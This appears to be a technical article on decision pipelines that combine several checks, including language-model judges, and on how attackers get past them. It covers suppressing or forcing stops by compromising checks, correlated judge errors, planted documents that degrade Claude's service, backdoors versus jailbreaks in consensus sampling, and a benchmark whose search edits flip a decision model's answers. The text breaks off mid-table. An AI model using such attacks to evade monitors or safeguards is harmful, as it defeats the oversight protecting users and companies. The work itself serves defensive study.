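If a pipeline stops when at least *k* of its *n* checks warn, an attacker who controls *m* checks can force a stop when *m* ≥ *k*. The attacker can suppress a stop when fewer than *k* honest checks remain, which requires *m* ≥ *n* − *k* + 1. These two thresholds add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* by one means the attacker needs one more check to force a stop and one fewer to suppress it. Resisting both attacks when *f* checks are compromised takes at least 2*f* + 1 checks, or three checks for one compromised check and five for two.

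Suppose three checks make independent errors, and each misses 1% of bad invoices and falsely warns about 2% of sound ones. If any one warning stops an invoice, a bad invoice gets through only when all three checks miss it, which has a probability of 0.01³. A sound invoice passes only when none of them warns, so the false-stop rate is 1 − 0.98³.

| Rule | Missed stops | False stops | Checks needed to force a stop | Checks needed to suppress a stop |
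|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 5.88% | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 2 | 2 |
| All of three | 2.97% | 0.0008% | 3 | 1 |

A two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single check. An attacker who compromises one of the three checks can't decide the outcome alone, but can raise either error rate to about twice that of a single uncompromised check. If the compromised check never warns, the other two must both warn to trigger a stop, and the rate of missed stops rises to 1.99%. If it always warns, one false warning from either of the others is enough, and the rate of false stops rises to 3.96%.

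Drawing the checks at random from a larger group adds another risk, because most of those drawn can be malicious even if most of the group is honest. If 30 of 100 verifiers are malicious, a random committee of five has a malicious majority about 16% of the time. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for verifying the output of language models that run on other people's machines, considers committees that fail this way. It lets an operator whose honest work the committee has rejected demand a second verification. The paper also describes the "lazy-verification problem". Since most work is honest, a verifier can save effort by approving everything, so the check can fail even without an attacker.

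### One input that fools every check

The error rates in the table assume that the three checks err independently, but a single crafted invoice can violate that assumption. If the checks use similar models or read the same field, an invoice that fools one may fool them all. If one bad invoice in 200 fools all three, any-of-three misses at least 0.5% of bad invoices, about 5,000 times the rate in the table. Shared errors also reduce false stops. In the extreme case, where the three checks always err together, any-of-three misses 1% and falsely stops 2%, the same as a single check.

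Several studies have measured how much the errors of language models overlap when the models act as judges of other text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the correct one. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using

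*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With *n* = 9 and *r* = 0.391, the nine judges were worth about 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never take the figure above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of those, so even a rule that let any dissenting judge block a verdict would have accepted 29 errors. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli included equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, so many were hard for people too, but difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between this panel and one whose judges made independent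 errors.

Choosing more varied judges helps only somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Errors were more correlated between two judges that differed only in their training seed (0.36 to 0.39) than across different models (0.24 on average). According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also among more accurate models. Replacing three mediocre checks with three excellent ones may therefore reduce errors overall but increase the share of errors that the checks have in common. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) concludes that majority voting is not a general way to make such judges more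 reliable.

These figures come from ordinary errors. An attacker who searches for inputs that every judge gets wrong will find them more often than 5.1% of the time, so the measured correlations are better read as a lower limit on the correlations under attack.

### Minority vetoes among model judges

Language-model judges tend to accept invalid work, which makes majority voting particularly weak at blocking it. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four "invalid" votes out of 14 were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

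The improvement is small, since this minority veto still let through 69% of the invalid feedback. About 7.5% of all the feedback was invalid, so in 1,000 items the veto would catch about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and reject about 42 of the 925 valid ones. Nearly two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. The study was mainly meant to estimate what share of a model's feedback is valid, and the veto reduced the largest error in those estimates from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points. Labelled examples were needed to set the threshold at four votes. A company without them would have to guess the threshold, and the best one for student programs may not suit invoices.

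Jain and colleagues also had to deal with missing votes, since about 9.7% of the judges' outputs were unusable, often because the format was wrong. A rule that rejects an item after four objections and a rule that accepts it after 11 approvals are identical when all 14 judges vote. When a vote is missing, the first rule ignores it and fails open, while the second in effect counts it as an objection and fails closed. Jain and colleagues found that rules counting approvals performed much worse when votes were missing, whereas the minority veto hardly changed, which is a good reason to count objections when outputs fail at random. But an attacker who can make a judge return a malformed answer could remove that judge's objection, so a pipeline under attack needs a separate response to missing votes.

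Giving every judge a full veto catches more wrong outputs but also rejects more correct ones. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested panels of one to six models that accepted a database query only if every member called it correct. They ran every possible panel on 492 queries. Some single judges accepted almost all correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but they also accepted fewer correct ones because each added judge is another chance to veto. Panels with weak judges tended to do worse than others of the same size.

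*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) shows that a majority vote can discard a judge's warning. Its panels of three judges could decide that evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was conflicting. In almost half of the cases where the panel wrongly gave a one-sided verdict, one judge had reported the conflict but the other two outvoted it. When a single report of conflict was enough to block a one-sided verdict, the panel recognised 89.3% of the conflicting cases. However, its accuracy on claims with a clear answer was 67.0%, compared with 78.0% for a single judge choosing from the same three verdicts.

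Close votes deserve particular caution, since an attacker may need to change only one judge's vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied a panel of seven judges who voted on whether code was correct. The panel rejected 33.7% of the correct code in close votes, compared with 7.5% in other votes. It also accepted more of the incorrect code in close votes, 53.6% compared with 39.1%. The paper tentatively attributes the rise in false rejections to the panel's having more strict judges than lenient ones. If so, a different panel might err in the other direction.

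Research on checking mathematical proofs has tried both plain and restrained vetoes. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) has a model examine a proof several times in parallel and rejects it as soon as any of these examinations reports an error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also looks for errors at several levels of detail, but rejects a proof only when an independent validation confirms one of them, and it sets an explicit limit on false rejections. The paper justifies this limit by noting that model-based checkers have found expert-confirmed errors in published papers, but that many of their other reports were wrong.

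Requiring another check to confirm objections is worthwhile only if that check is better than the others, for example because it takes longer or consults a different source. Suppose any of the three invoice checks can object, and a fourth check with the same error rates has to confirm the objection. False stops fall from 5.88% to about 0.12%, the same as with two-of-three. But the fourth check misses 1% of the bad invoices, so missed stops rise to about 1%, compared with 0.03% for two-of-three. An attacker can also cancel every objection by fooling the fourth check.

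### Responses between a warning and a stop

When a pipeline flags an invoice as doubtful, the company can respond without refusing it, for example by holding the payment for a day, phoning the supplier, or paying for only the 90 chairs that arrived. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, also uses several responses milder than refusal for requests that its automated safety checks flag.

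| Response | For the chair invoice | In Anthropic's services |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold the payment for a day | Pause the conversation until the user edits the message or chooses another model |
| Extra verification | Phone the supplier | Let organisations with a legitimate purpose apply for fewer restrictions |
| Restricted mode | Pay for the 90 chairs received | Help with secure coding but limit help with offensive hacking |
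| Fallback | Pass the invoice to a slower process | Run the request on a less capable model |
| Refusal | Block the invoice | Block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning |

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's Opus 5.5 model passes certain hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8 and certain biology requests to Opus 5. By default, the switch is automatic and the user sees a notice. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead.

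Fallback makes sense when the substitute can do less harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives this reason for sending flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, a less capable model that cannot help a malicious user as much. It accepts the burden on legitimate users because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) calls the Fable 5 safeguards "deliberately conservative". This reasoning does not apply to every pipeline. Paying 90% of a fraudulent invoice still sends most of the money to the fraudster, so a restricted mode helps there only if the doubt is about the missing chairs and not the supplier.

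A graded response can also turn into a hard stop when there isn't enough capacity to carry it out. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that if the substitute model is overloaded, the service skips it and returns the refusal. It advises developers to reserve enough capacity, because otherwise "fallbacks degrade to refusals under load". A clerk who can phone 20 suppliers a day but receives 200 doubtful invoices has the same problem.

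After a fallback, the service may also send later requests in that conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, to avoid attempts that it would probably refuse again. The safety checks examine files and search results as well as the user's messages, so third-party material can trigger the switch. Anthropic mentions this to explain the switch to puzzled users, but it also means that someone who supplies a document might be able to degrade the service for whoever opens it.

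Anthropic also charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards by making them more expensive. It does this only in categories where it has measured few false positives, including biology, so honest users are rarely charged for requests refused by mistake.

### Soft penalties or vetoes

One argument for soft penalties is that any single check can be wrong. If ten independent checks can each veto an invoice, and each has a false-warning rate of 2%, together they stop about 18% of valid invoices. Averaging the checks lets accurate ones offset a wrong one, and it limits the effect of compromising a single check. In an equally weighted average of five checks scored from 0 to 1, a compromised check can move the result by at most 0.2.

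There is also a theoretical argument for logarithmic pooling. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that if the weights add up to one, combining the opinions and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each opinion first and then combining them. Logarithmic pools are the only rules with this property among those that calculate the pooled probability of each outcome from the individual probabilities of that outcome. With any other such rule, the decision on an invoice could depend on whether new evidence arrived before or after the pipeline combined the scores.

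These arguments take the evidence as given, but an attacker can manufacture some of it. Suppose the fifth check returns 0.02 and the other four return 0.80. The logarithmic pool is then about 0.58, and the company does not pay. If the fraudster improves the invoice until the four checks return 0.92, the pool rises to about 0.76 and the company pays, although whatever caused the warning has not changed. Consistent updating doesn't prevent this, because the pool treats false evidence the same way as true evidence.

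Vetoes suit failures that nothing else can make up for. If the bank account belongs to a stranger, correct quantities and a familiar layout will not bring the money back. Engineers treat physical limits the same way. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) discusses a European standard for spacecraft electronics that limits the voltage on a power transistor to 80% of its rating or to a limit found in radiation tests, whichever is lower. The first limit would allow 72 volts on one transistor rated at 90, but parts in the test began to fail just above 65, and a high rating can't compensate for that. If nobody has tested the part, O'Hare treats the decision as pending instead of accepting the first limit alone.

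A veto gives power to anyone who can trigger it, and a faulty check can trigger one by mistake. This is mostly a problem when vetoes are given to too many checks. A company can reserve them for a few checks with low false-warning rates, preferably ones that rely on evidence the attacker cannot write, and combine the warnings from the rest. It can also let a veto escalate the invoice to a clerk instead of rejecting it, so that the supplier can still be paid after a false stop, though the clerk has to spend time reviewing it.

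The choice for each check depends on how often it is right when it alone warns. The company can count how many past invoices were bad when that check warned and all the others approved. With the costs used earlier, where automatically paying a sound invoice gains $2, paying a bad one loses $500 and escalation costs $10, escalation is the better choice once more than 12 in 502 of these invoices, or about 2.4%, are bad. A check whose lone warnings are right one time in ten therefore justifies escalation, even though it is usually wrong. Such invoices may be rare in the records, and an attacker can raise the proportion that are bad by sending more frauds that only one check detects, or lower it by making that check warn about sound invoices.

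## What an option to decline can guarantee against an attacker

A check's accuracy can be measured on past invoices, but an attacker can send invoices unlike any of them. Researchers have therefore tried to prove guarantees that cover every attack of a given kind. Several such guarantees exist for systems that may decline to answer, and each depends on assumptions about the attacker, the data or the models.

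In the most common formal setting, *x* is an input, such as a scanned invoice, and *y* is its correct label. The attacker replaces *x* with an altered version *x*′ whose distance from *x* is at most a budget *ε*. For images, the distance may be the largest change to any pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The system receives only *x*′ and either returns a label or declines. The correct label is still *y*, because the setting assumes changes within the budget do not alter what the image shows. Unlike the earlier *δ*, which limited the change to the score, *ε* limits the change to the input.

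### What a declined answer costs

A system that must always answer fails on *x* if it mislabels any *x*′ within the budget. Researchers usually say that a system that may decline fails if it doesn't label the unaltered *x* correctly, or if it mislabels any *x*′ within the budget. Declining an altered input does not count as a failure under this definition.

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups trained image classifiers to reject attacked inputs. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes the main methods. Laidlaw and Feizi's method learned a classifier together with the region where it should abstain. Stutz and colleagues used attacked images to train the classifier's confidence, so that a confidence threshold might also reject attacks not seen in training. Sheikholeslami and colleagues adapted certified methods, which prove for an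 individual input that no attack within the budget can succeed. The methods of Kato and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, date from the same period.

A measure that doesn't penalize rejection can hide a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues tested the classifier of Stutz and colleagues on handwritten digits, allowing alterations of up to 0.4. It declined only 1.82% of the unaltered images and succeeded on 75.50% of the images under the usual definition. But an attacker could make it decline 99.30% of the images, and so force a stop, by altering each one by no more than 0.02, a twentieth of the limit.

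Chen and colleagues propose penalizing rejection according to the size of the change, which they call stratified rejection. Let *r* now be the distance between *x* and *x*′. In the simplest version, the penalty for declining is 1 − *r*/*ε*. With a budget *ε* of 0.4, the penalty is 0.95 for declining an image altered by 0.02 and 0.25 for declining one altered by 0.3. The penalty for a wrong label is always 1, and the attacker picks the alteration that gives the system the largest penalty. Another version sets the penalty for declining at 1 for changes up to a set size and 0 for larger ones.

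Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve so that evaluators don't have to commit to one penalty for declining. For each *α* between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of inputs on which the system fails if it must correctly label every change of size up to *αε* and may decline larger ones. If declining a change of size *r* carries a penalty of 1 − *r*/*ε*, the total loss is the average height of this curve. For the digit classifier, the curve starts at 24.5% and is at least 99.3% from *α* = 0.05 onwards, so the total loss is at least 0.955, compared with 0.245 when declining carries no penalty.

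The penalty for declining is smaller for large changes because there may be no system that can label a heavily altered image. A smaller penalty is fair when judging a classifier, but a clerk's review costs $10 however much the attacker changed the image. A company worried about attackers forcing its pipeline to stop would need a penalty that never falls to zero.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

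Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, apart from computing time, detecting altered inputs is as hard as correctly labelling inputs altered half as much. Many researchers had assumed that detection would be easier.

Suppose a detector labels an input *x* correctly and, for every altered version within distance *ε*, either declines or gives the correct label. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to *ε*/2 without declining. Given an altered input *x*′ within *ε*/2 of *x*, the classifier runs the detector and returns its label if there is one. If the detector declines, the classifier searches all inputs within *ε*/2 of *x*′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input. The search always succeeds because *x* is in range and the detector accepts it. Any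 input the search finds is within *ε* of *x*, so its label is correct.

The search would take far too long on real images, but it can be used to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. One paper reported that its detector had 75% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at a budget of 2.9 in another measure of distance. That result implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One of these detectors was said to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the papers included no tests against adaptive attackers.

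The claims could still be true, since a very slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. Certified methods, whose figures are proven, fit his result closely. A certified classifier reached 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

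Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of up to *ε*/2 can be turned into a detector for changes of up to *ε*. The detector declines *x*′ whenever some input within *ε*/2 of it gets a different label, so it also declines unaltered inputs close to a boundary between labels. If the classifier is right on 95% of unaltered images but withstands attack on only 60%, the detector is guaranteed to answer correctly on only those 60%.

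Chen and colleagues show how the factor of two shrinks when the system is not allowed to decline small changes. They start with a two-label classifier and decline every input within a distance *wε* of its boundary. The resulting system's error at the point *α* on the curve is at most the original classifier's error at a budget of (*α* + *w*)*ε* or (1 − *w*)*ε*, whichever is larger. The best *w* makes these equal, giving a budget of (1 + *α*)*ε*/2. With free rejection, *α* is 0 and the budget halves, as in Tramèr's result. At *α* = 0.5 it falls only to 0.75*ε*, and at *α* = 1 declining brings no gain. Chen and colleagues prove that for some data no system can beat their bound. Their training method based on this analysis lowered the total loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

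Declining more inputs also worsens performance on unaltered ones. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) keep the boundary between two labels fixed and enlarge the region in which the classifier abstains. They count an unaltered input as an error if the classifier mislabels or declines it, but an attacked input only if the classifier accepts it with a wrong label. Enlarging the region raises the error rate on unaltered inputs and lowers it on attacked ones, however the designer chose the region.

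The proof compares a region only with one that contains it. Suppose one region declines 5% of sound invoices and stops 40% of frauds, and another declines 3% and stops 60%. The second is better on both counts, which the theorem allows because neither region contains the other. The proof also assumes that the attacks stay the same when the region grows. An attacker who responds to the change may find other inputs that still get through, in which case the company declines more sound invoices without stopping more fraud.

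### Patches that cover part of an image

Tramèr's proof does not cover an attacker who changes one small area of an image as much as he likes, for example with a sticker on an invoice. The proof adds two distances together, but patch sizes don't add up that way, because a single patch of twice the size can't cover two small patches in opposite corners.

A certified detector can protect an image classifier against an attacker who can alter only a patch of limited size. It makes many copies of the image, masks a different square in each so that at least one mask completely covers any such patch, and declines to answer unless all the copies get the same label. Suppose the classifier would label every masked copy of the unaltered image correctly. If an attacker adds a patch, the copy whose mask covers it is identical to the corresponding copy of the unaltered image, so it still gets the correct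 label. The detector therefore either gives the correct label or declines to answer.

Wherever the patch is, at least one mask has to cover it completely. If the patch is up to *p* pixels wide and the mask moves *m* pixels at a time, the mask must be at least *p* + *m* − 1 pixels wide. A patch of 10 pixels and steps of 5 require a mask of 14 pixels. On an image of 100 by 100 pixels, this mask needs 19 positions along each side, so the classifier has to label 361 masked copies of the image.

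The system declines any clean image whose label changes under some mask, which may happen often if the label depends on one small detail, such as the total on an invoice. An attacker can also make the system decline by using a patch that changes the label of a single masked copy. If the patch is larger than assumed, or if there are two patches far apart, there may be no mask that removes the whole attack, and all the masked copies could get the same wrong label.

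### Arbitrary inputs in a batch

Threat models based on budgets or patches assume that the attacker starts from a legitimate input, but a fraudster can write an invoice from scratch. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the attacker choose any inputs, with full knowledge of the classifier. In return, they assume that the system can examine a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before answering, and that the correct rule belongs to a known class and stays the same after training.

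Examining invoices in a batch helps against an attacker who keeps resending one that the classifier gets wrong, because a thousand copies form a suspicious cluster even if each copy looks normal.

The method, called Rejectron, first trains a classifier on labelled examples. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees on many inputs in the batch. The training data don't show which of the two is right, so Rejectron declines the inputs on which they disagree. It repeats this until no such rule disagrees with the classifier's remaining answers on more than a share *e* of the batch. The correct rule is one of the candidates, so those answers are wrong on at most a share *e* of the batch.

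How small *e* can be depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The rules "pay every invoice below some limit" have a VC dimension of 1. They can pay or hold any one invoice, but they can't hold a small invoice and pay a larger one. With *n* training examples, a batch of *n* inputs and 95% confidence, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error rate and the share of clean inputs declined are both at most

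*e* = √((2*d*/*n*) log₂ 2*n*) + (log₂ 20)/*n*.

For a class with *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, the bound is about 5.9%. If a wrong payment costs $500, a company could tolerate 2.4%, and *n* would have to be about 700,000 to bring the bound that low. If a wrong payment costs $50,000, the company could tolerate only 0.024%, which would require an *n* of about 12 billion.

The error rate is calculated over the whole batch, including declined inputs. If attacks fill 90% of the batch and Rejectron declines them all, errors on 5.9% of the batch could be 59% of the answers it gives. The theorem also sets no limit on how much of the batch Rejectron declines in total, since an attacker can fill the batch with inputs that should be declined.

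In general, no method could improve the bound much. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some classes, errors and false rejections together are at least a constant times √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of training examples or the batch size, whichever is smaller. A pipeline that must decide each invoice on arrival has a batch size of one, so it can't use this guarantee, though one that collects payments overnight could. The guarantee also weakens quickly when the best rule in the class is sometimes wrong. If that rule errs on a share *η* of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √*η*, so an error rate of 1% can mean a bound of around 10%.

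### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) handles inputs one at a time, without needing a batch. Clean inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an attacker may insert any number of others among them. After each answer, the system learns the correct label. A wrong answer always counts against the system, but declining to answer counts only if the input was clean.

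Suppose clerks approve every invoice below a limit that the pipeline has to learn. So far, the largest approved invoice was for $4,000 and the smallest refused one was for $6,000. An attacker can keep sending amounts between the two, and a pipeline that must always answer could repeatedly get them wrong. A pipeline that declines whenever the amount falls in this gap never makes a mistake. After *n* clean invoices, the next clean one falls in the gap with a probability of at most about 2/*n*, so over 100,000 clean invoices the pipeline declines at most about 23 of them on average.

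With more complex classes, a method that declines whenever the remaining rules disagree can decline far too often, so it has to risk some mistakes. Goel and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by the probability that the remaining rules can label a set of fresh clean inputs in every possible way. For each new input, the method calculates this probability under each of the two possible labels. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, the method declines. Otherwise it picks the label with the higher value, so if that label is wrong, the probability falls by at least 40%. Clean inputs seldom leave both values high, so there are few false stops.

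If the system knows the distribution of clean inputs, this method makes at most *d*² ln *T* mistakes on average over *T* inputs and declines at most 6*d* clean ones. For *d* = 10 and *T* = 100,000, that is about 1,150 mistakes and 60 declined clean inputs, however many inputs the attacker inserts. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by combining all the levels of uncertainty into one measure. For any *β* > 0, the improved method makes at most *d* ln(1 + *β*)/ln(4/3) mistakes and declines at most 2*T*/*β* clean inputs on average. The table gives the results for the same *d* and *T*.

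| *β* | Mistakes, at most | Clean inputs declined on average, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 2 |

If a wrong payment costs $500 and a review costs $10, the bounds on total cost are $100,000, $122,000 and about $200,000, so the setting with the fewest false stops has the highest bound. These bounds exclude the cost of reviewing inputs that the attacker inserted. If an attacker sends a million invoices and the system declines them all, neither column changes, but a clerk still has to review the invoices.

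Knowing the distribution of clean inputs is a strong assumption. Without it, Goel and colleagues had results only for special classes, with errors growing roughly as √*T*. The 2025 thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* offers corrections to that part of their argument. Blanchard and colleagues now cover every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the attacker fixes all insertions in advance. The best balance in that case is on the order of √(*dT*) mistakes and as many declined clean inputs, or about 1,000 of each in the example, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that no method can do better for every class.

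The known results are much weaker against an attacker who adapts to earlier decisions. For linear rules on *p* measurements, the bound on mistakes over *T* inputs includes a term of order *p*⁵ ln⁵ *T*. With only two measurements and 100,000 inputs, this term is about 6.5 million before any constant factor, so the bound guarantees nothing for a stream of that length.

All these methods also need correct labels, at least for the inputs they answer. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch, starts work on that branch and soon learns whether it guessed right. But a company that pays a false invoice may not find out for months, and until then the attacker can repeat the fraud. Wrong labels can also eliminate the correct rule. The 2025 thesis handles randomly wrong labels, but only for thresholds such as the invoice limit, and only when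 the distribution is known.

### Agreement among generative models

The guarantees described so far require a correct label for each input. But a prompt to a generative model can have many acceptable answers, and some harmful answers, such as code with a hidden flaw, may be impossible to recognise by inspection. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead use the probabilities that several models assign to the same answer. They assume some of the models are safe, without knowing which.

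The method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability of that answer under every model. If the company believes that *s* of the models are safe, the method accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest values divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after *R* failed rounds it declines to answer. An answer that is likely under only one model has little chance of acceptance.

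Suppose three models decide whether to pay a false invoice. Two are honest and assign "pay" probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, while an attacker controls the third, which always answers "pay". If the system followed one model picked at random, it would pay the invoice 35% of the time. With *s* = 2 and one round, consensus sampling pays it 2.5% of the time, holds it 48.5% of the time and declines 49% of the time. Allowing three rounds cuts declines to 11.8% but raises payments to 4.3%.

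Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of a harmful answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models, whatever the other models do. In the three-round example, the limit is 3 × 0.025, or 7.5%. The guarantee applies to each request separately, so the attacker's overall chance of success grows with each attempt. At 4.3% per attempt, an attacker who can submit the invoice 16 times has about an even chance of getting it paid.

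Keeping the number of declined answers low also requires that a majority of the models be safe and that the safe models give similar probabilities to the same answers. If two of three models are safe and their probabilities overlap by at least 0.2, the chance of declining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. Bringing that below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' risk. For long texts, the overlap can be so small that the method almost always declines. The method suits typed decision models better because they have only a few possible answers.

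The assumption about safe models can fail when one input fools several of them. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker would have to plant in several models, while a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards and often works on many models. If both honest models accept a false invoice, their own risk is high, so the bound is worthless.

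Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts, with one of three sources hiding a number in its images. The method never returned an image with a hidden number. It declined 37% of the time with one round and did not decline at all with four. However, with only 30 prompts, the true rate of harmful images could be as high as 12%. The attack was also deliberately simple.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling declines too often and that models under an attacker's control can weaken it by giving safe answers a low probability. In the invoice example, the third model gives "hold" a probability of zero. This makes "hold" less likely to be accepted and nearly doubles the share of "pay" among the answers given, from 2.5% to 4.9%, but the original limit on risk still applies.

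The paper's alternative never declines. After *R* failed rounds, it returns one of the answers it had rejected, chosen by a rule meant to reduce the influence of hostile models. Its proof treats the chance of reaching this stage as negligible, which is reasonable only if the models overlap substantially. In the invoice example with three rounds, the method would reach this stage 11.8% of the time, and the proof gives no useful limit on the risk of those answers. The less the safe models overlap, the more often the method returns such an answer when the original would have declined.

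## Confidence thresholds under attack

Guarantees like these depend on assumptions that a company can rarely check, so it also needs to know how the models it uses behave under attack. In 2026, several research groups measured this for typed decision models. These models suit a confidence gate because every answer comes with a number that software can compare with a threshold.

### Typed decision models and their thresholds

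A request to a typed decision model contains the material to judge, such as a customer's message, and one or more questions with their permitted answers. The best-known model is Jev, from the start-up TypeSafe AI. Jev can estimate the probability that a statement is true, pick one of several named options, or rate the material on a scale. For options and ratings, it also returns a confidence value, which AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes as a summary of how concentrated the probabilities are.

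TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* reports that Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain had added support for it to their developer tools by 19 September. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened a rival service, the Decisions API, to all customers on 22 October. In one of the article's examples, a shop asks the model how likely it is that a product is visibly damaged, and has it choose between a return, an exchange and a repair. If the customer took the photo of the product, the evidence comes from the person who wants the refund.

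TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI открыла новый API*, OpenAI adapted its existing Luna model for speed instead of building a specially calibrated one. Jev can return only permitted answers, but these can still be wrong, even though TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that it can't hallucinate.

The developer, not the model, decides what to do with the model's confidence, as Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* points out. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists "confidence-gated routing" as a design pattern. According to *JevAdvBench*, the documentation suggests that a service might send yes-or-no answers with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to a reviewer. One of the documentation's routing examples uses a threshold of 0.8, and a banking example defers below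 0.5 and approves a transfer above 0.9. *Tuning Confidence Thresholds*, from the documentation of the classifier vendor Nyckel, suggests starting points of 0.85 for routing support tickets, 0.90 for content moderation and at least 0.95 for medical triage or action against fraud, and advises customers to begin cautiously.

Such thresholds can be too low even without an attacker. In the earlier invoice example, each sound payment gains $2 and each escalation costs $10. With those figures, a threshold of 0.90 is right if a wrong payment costs $118, and 0.95 is right if it costs $238. Many bank transfers are much larger than that.

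### How JevAdvBench attacks a decision

*JevAdvBench* contains 862 questions in 71 scenarios, including support requests, content moderation and checks on the actions of software agents. Many of the scenarios come from TypeSafe's documentation. The attacker can write part of the material that Jev judges, see the probabilities it returns and try again, but can't see inside the model. Three of the twelve kinds of edit also require control over the list of options, which outsiders seldom have.

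For most kinds of edit, a language model proposes up to 24 versions at a time. The benchmark sends each one to Jev, and the model uses the results to propose the next batch. On a sample of 465 pairs of a question and a kind of edit, the first proposal alone flipped 13.1% of the decisions, while the full search flipped 43.2%. Successful arguments and commands needed a median of 24 queries. At the Jev price given by Tech Trenches, 24 queries of 1,000 tokens each would cost about a tenth of a cent.

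A model is right to change its decision when an edit changes the correct answer, for example by adding a fact that makes an insurance claim valid. The researchers therefore had language models review all 7,802 edits and kept the 5,586 that appeared to leave the correct answer unchanged. Without this review, adding options that nearly match the correct one would seem to flip 38.4% of decisions instead of 8.3%, mostly because many of the new options restated the correct answer.

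The benchmark counts only attacks on questions that Jev answers correctly without them. Jev's answers vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers sent the unchanged questions again. Jev got 4 of 2,388 wrong, which gives a noise floor of 0.17%. An attack counts as successful only if Jev answers wrongly at least twice in three tries, so random variation explains almost none of the successes.

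Overall, the attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. The table shows how much this varied and what happened when a service acted on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Kind of edit | Correct decisions flipped | Still automated at 0.8 | Wrong among those | Wrong automated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed characters | 24.1% | 72.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
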